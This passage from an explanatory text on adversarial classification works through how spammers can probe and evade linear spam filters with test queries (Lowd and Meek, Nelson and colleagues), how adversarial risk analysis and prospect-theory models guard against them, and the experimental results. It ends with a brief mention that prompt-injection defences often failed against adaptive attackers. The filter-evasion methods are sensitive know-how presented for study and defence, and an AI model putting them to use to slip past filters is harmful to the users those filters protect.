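The three-word filter has the same weakness. Suppose the spammer pays once to add "meeting" to a message with only "free", sends it twice, and needs only one copy to arrive. The spammer's chance of success rises from 2/3 to 8/9, so the disguise now earns 1.5 × 8/9 − 1 = 0.33 instead of breaking even. If the spammer sends all its mail twice, the filter's utility falls from 0.400 to −0.158. Operators who expect two tries can make disguises unprofitable again by raising the detection probabilities to 0.58 for "free, meeting" and 0.81 for "free, thanks". The filter's utility is then 0.342, still better than that of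 the best fixed rule.

Another remedy is to make the random decision once for each input and then reuse it. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against people who try to copy a model by querying it, does this with a fixed secret seed, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. However, any mistake on an input is then permanent. A spam filter would also have to decide what counts as the same input. If the decision depends on the full text, a spammer can get a new draw by changing a comma. If it depends only on which of the three words are present, there are just eight decisions, and a spammer can discover them with a few test messages.

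## When the players do not know each other's costs or the model

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter's weights and that the operators know the spammer's gains and costs. Without this knowledge, the spammer has to learn about the filter by testing it, and the operators have to guess how the spammer will behave.

### Learning about a filter from test messages

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly. Real adversaries have to combine what they already know with observation and experiments. A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which arrive.

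The spammer doesn't need to learn the whole rule this way, only enough to find a low-cost disguise. Lowd and Meek's adversary knows the features and starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes. The adversary can submit any other item and see the classifier's prediction. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse an item x is for the adversary than the one it would ideally send, and the minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among items that pass.

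A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always finds an item with this minimal cost in polynomially many queries. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of a description of the classifier and the two starting items. The set is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm, under the same limit on queries, always finds an item that passes and costs at most k times the minimum.

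Some classifiers are hard for an adversary to learn about through testing. Suppose a filter passes only two messages, and the spammer knows only the higher-cost one. Testing other messages gives no clue to the lower-cost one, so the spammer may have to try exponentially many. But such a filter would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

Linear classifiers, including naive Bayes, reveal much more. Lowd and Meek prove two theorems about them:

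- If the features are continuous and each change has a cost proportional to its size, linear classifiers are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero. The adversary can get as close to the minimum cost as it likes. The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the required precision and of the ratios between the weights.
- If the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, linear classifiers are ACRE 2-learnable. The adversary can always find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum. The basic method needs at most on the order of n⁴ queries for n features.

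The result for yes-or-no features is surprising because deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight may matter only when the other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination can require solving a subset sum problem. The spammer can ignore these words and still find a good disguise.

A disguise that costs twice the minimum can still lose money, as it would against the three-word filter. But that filter has so few words that the spammer needs at most two test messages to discover that adding "meeting" works.

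### How many queries it takes in practice

For 1,000 words, n⁴ is a trillion queries, but the tests needed far fewer. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. Their simulated spammer did not know the full list of features and mostly changed easily guessed English words. The table shows medians over up to 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
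|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

No disguise cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. A random list of 1,000 words worked about as well as the common ones. These figures leave out 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter. In those runs the spammer never found a word in the body of the message that changed the filter's decision, so the search could not begin. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

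### How far secrecy protects a classifier

A classifier with a complicated boundary can be very hard to copy but still easy to evade. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the results to classifiers for which either the flagged items or the passed ones form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. These include linear classifiers and several kinds of anomaly detector. Learning the whole boundary of such a region can take exponentially many queries. But if the adversary's cost is a weighted sum of its changes, it can find a disguise close to the minimum cost with only polynomially many.

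Both papers assume that the classifier stays fixed during the search and always gives the same answer to the same item. Lowd and Meek leave open what happens when a filter gives noisy answers or its operators retrain it frequently. The operators may also notice the search. Nelson and colleagues start their search from the item the adversary wants to send, and acknowledge that this makes the adversary's intentions easier to infer.

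If the weights are secret, a spammer must therefore send some thousands of test messages and settle for a slightly worse disguise. This does little to protect a filter that anyone can test for free, especially if the spammer then sends the same message to millions of people. Secrecy probably helps a bank more, since each test is an attempted payment that may lead the bank to cancel the stolen card.

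### Putting probabilities on the adversary

The operators can't run similar experiments to measure spammers' gains and costs. Hardt and colleagues' method for strategic classification tolerated some errors in the assumed costs, but a wrong estimate can make the corrected three-word filter worse than no filter. Roussillon and Loiseau's method allows for several types of adversary but still requires each type's payoffs.

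Naveiro and colleagues drop the assumption of common knowledge and use adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes this method as a decision-theoretic alternative to game theory. The analyst chooses the action that maximises one player's expected utility, treating the opponent's action as uncertain. The analyst may be unsure of the opponent's utilities, beliefs and resources, and whether the opponent is looking for an equilibrium or following a simpler rule.

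For a filter, the conditional utility of a prediction for an observed message x′ is proportional to

U_C(prediction, +) · P(+) · Σ_x P(x|+) · P_A(x′|x, +) + U_C(prediction, −) · P(−) · P(x′|−)

This is the corrected 2004 rule, except that P_A(x′|x, +), the probability that the spammer turns x into x′, no longer has to be 0 or 1.

To estimate that probability, the operators put themselves in the spammer's position. Suppose the spammer thinks the filter will flag a version x″ of its message with probability p. If it is neutral about risk, its expected utility from sending that version is

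p · U_A(+,+) + (1 − p) · U_A(−,+) − W(x, x″)

The operators don't know U_A, W or p, so they give each a probability distribution and simulate the spammer's choice:

1. Train naive Bayes on unaltered mail to get P(+), P(x|+) and P(x|−).
2. When x′ arrives, list the spam messages x that could have become x′.
3. For each x, draw many random sets of gains, costs and beliefs for the spammer. For each set, find the version of x with the highest expected utility.
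4. Estimate P_A(x′|x, +) as the share of draws in which that version is x′.
5. Put the estimates into the rule and choose the prediction with the higher utility.

Suppose the operators of the three-word filter think that adding a word costs between 1 and 2, with all values equally likely, and that the spammer still expects the original filter. Adding "meeting" is profitable when the cost is below 1.5, which is true in half the draws. The odds of spam are then 9.6 for messages with only "free" and 11.7 for those with "free" and "meeting", so the filter flags both. It passes those with "free" and "thanks" (3.6) and those with all three words (4.4). The table compares its utility with that of the two earlier filters:

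| Filter | Cost above 1.5 | Cost below 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.445 | −0.275 | 0.085 |
| Corrected for "meeting" | −0.195 | 0.525 | 0.165 |
| Using the 50% probability | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.310 |

The new filter is the best choice of the three for operators who don't know the true cost, although for any known cost one of the other two is better.

### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on the collection of 4,601 messages, 1,813 of them spam. They trained on three quarters of the messages, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The simulated spammer gained 5 for each delivered message and lost 5 for each blocked one and 0.5 for each added word. The classifier assumed gains and losses very close to 5 and a per-word cost between 0.4 and 0.6, and used 1,000 draws for each estimate. It also assumed the spammer liked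 taking risks, to a degree that varied between draws.

The table shows the results when both kinds of error were equally bad, and the results of a test in which the spammer could add two words. For that test, the classifier considered only half of the possible originals, and the researchers added two more collections.

| Collection | Words added | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, risk analysis | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, risk analysis |
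|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,601 messages | up to 1 | 0.761 | 0.919 | 50% | 18% |
| 4,601 messages | up to 2 | 0.724 | 0.904 | 60% | 19% |
| Enron | up to 2 | 0.534 | 0.824 | 100% | 31% |
| Ling-Spam | up to 2 | 0.800 | 0.958 | 100% | 6% |

In the one-word test, the new classifier flagged 1.9% of legitimate mail. The paper gives 68% for naive Bayes, but that rate is impossible with an accuracy of 0.761, while 6.8% is consistent with it. On the Enron mail, the new classifier still flagged 13% of legitimate messages, far too many for a real filter.

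The simulated spammer's gains and costs were very close to what the classifier assumed, so the tests mentioned earlier, which varied the spammer's beliefs about the filter, are better evidence for the method.

### What the simulation costs

Classifying one message takes about K · |X′| · G operations, where K is the number of draws per possible original, |X′| is the number of possible originals and G is the number of operations needed to simulate one choice. If the spammer could change any of the 54 words, there would be 2^54 possible originals, or about 18 million billion. If the spammer can add only one word, a message with 20 of the words has 21 possible originals and needs 21,000 draws, at 1,000 per original.

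Sampling the originals reduces the time further. Using half of them made the typical calculation twice as fast and lowered accuracy from 0.919 to 0.905. Using a tenth of them lowered accuracy to 0.841, which was still better than naive Bayes. Splitting the calculation across a 16-core processor made it almost five times as fast.

Even so, the filter has to run a simulation for every message it receives. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) move this work to the training stage, so predictions are no slower than usual. Their method simulates a range of possible attacks on each training item and fits the model to label the item correctly on average across them. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the designer is certain of the attack. Arce and colleagues report that this training can also protect a model against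 kinds of attack it has never seen.

### Can anyone justify these probabilities?

Kadane and Larkey explored using subjective probabilities for an opponent's actions in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). Harsanyi raised the main objection in his reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that abandoning game theory's solutions throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

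The three-word filter can fail if its operators allow for uncertainty about the spammer's cost but forget that the spammer will respond to the new filter. If adding a word costs less than 1.5 and the spammer learns that the filter now uses the 50% probability, it can add "thanks" instead of "meeting". All spam then gets through, and the filter's utility falls from 0.310 to −0.330.

Banks and colleagues reply that adversarial risk analysis derives the probabilities of the opponent's actions from a model of the opponent's own decision, so the analyst does not have to invent them directly and can use whatever is known about the opponent's rationality. For example, the method gives an action a probability of zero if it is worse for the opponent than another action under every utility the analyst considers possible. When the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, the method gives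 the same answer as a Bayesian game. Operators who expected the spammer to see the filter would return to the best fixed rule, with its utility of 0.25.

This answers Harsanyi's point about rationality, but the operators still have to choose the distributions. The hardest is the one that describes what the spammer believes about the filter. That may depend on what the spammer thinks the operators believe about the spammer, and so on. Banks and colleagues suggest following this chain of beliefs until no more information is available, then using a distribution that favours no answer over another. They note that people in experiments rarely reason more than two levels deep, and concede that every version of the analysis takes significant effort. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one level. They assume that the spammer's estimate of being caught is centred on the filter's own probability that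 the message is spam.

Assuming the costs are known puts all the probability on one value, which is harder to justify than a range of values unless the operators have good evidence for that value.

### Adversaries who do not maximise expected gain

Adversarial risk analysis can also include opponents who don't optimise. An analyst might give a one-third chance each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who ignores the other player, and one who best responds to a player who ignores them. The analyst can also predict from past behaviour. If 70 of 98 earlier spams had an added word, and the operators start with a count of 1 for each possibility, they would estimate a 71/100 chance that the next spam has one. But counts collected under one filter are a poor guide to what spammers will do after the filter changes.

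*Beyond Rational Illusion* uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give small probabilities too much weight. In the paper's model, a person who changes features x to x′ gets the utility

w(p) · (1 − r)^α − κ · w(1 − p) · r^β − κ · λ · c(x, x′)^β

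Here p is the chance of acceptance after the change, and r is the person's rough estimate, from 0 to 1, of how close they already are to acceptance. The cost of the change is c, and λ is its weight. The exponents α and β are at most 1, and when they are below 1, each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. The number κ, usually 2.25 in the experiments, makes losses and effort count more than gains.

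The function w distorts probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, an 80% chance feels like 60% and a 5% chance feels like 13%. (The paper gives 20% for the second, which does not follow from its formula.)

A classifier that expects rational responses may then guard against changes that people don't make, which the paper calls over-defence. For instance, a spammer who feels costs 2.25 times as strongly as gains would experience the added word as a loss of 2.25, more than the 1.5 that delivery is worth. The spammer would leave their messages alone, and correcting the three-word filter would do more harm than good. The opposite failure, under-defence, occurs when people change more than a rational person would, perhaps because they fear rejection or overestimate their chances.

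The paper compares a logistic regression trained against rational responses with one trained against responses from the prospect model. The table shows their accuracy when the simulated people in the test were rational and when they were biased:

| Dataset | Rational people, rational model | Rational people, prospect model | Biased people, rational model | Biased people, prospect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
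| Adult | 78.5% | 75.3% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Credit | 76.1% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Diabetes | 70.3% | 71.2% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| German | 74.3% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 79.4% |
| Spam | 83.9% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 89.3% |
| Synthetic | 81.6% | 80.4% | 73.2% | 85.2% |

The prospect model gained 9 to 13 percentage points when people were biased and lost at most about 3 when they were rational. In a mixed population where only 20% were rational, it gained 4 to 9 points. Each of the three psychological effects improved accuracy, which in a separate test was 78.9% with all three, 77.5% to 77.8% with any two, and 73.5% to 75.9% with any one. The paper describes the reference point as the most important effect, but removing it lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing either of the others.

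These gains are probably larger than they would be in a real system, because the test simulated biased people using the same psychological effects that were built into the classifier. The paper proposes learning the parameters from pairs of original and altered features, but a spam filter normally receives only the altered message. It is also unclear whether prospect theory describes professional spammers, because they can use a program that tests thousands of messages and sends the lowest-cost one that gets through, and loss aversion would not affect that choice.

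Underestimating the adversary is also a common mistake in testing. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found that defences that looked strong against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them. These evaluations include *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) and work that *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews.
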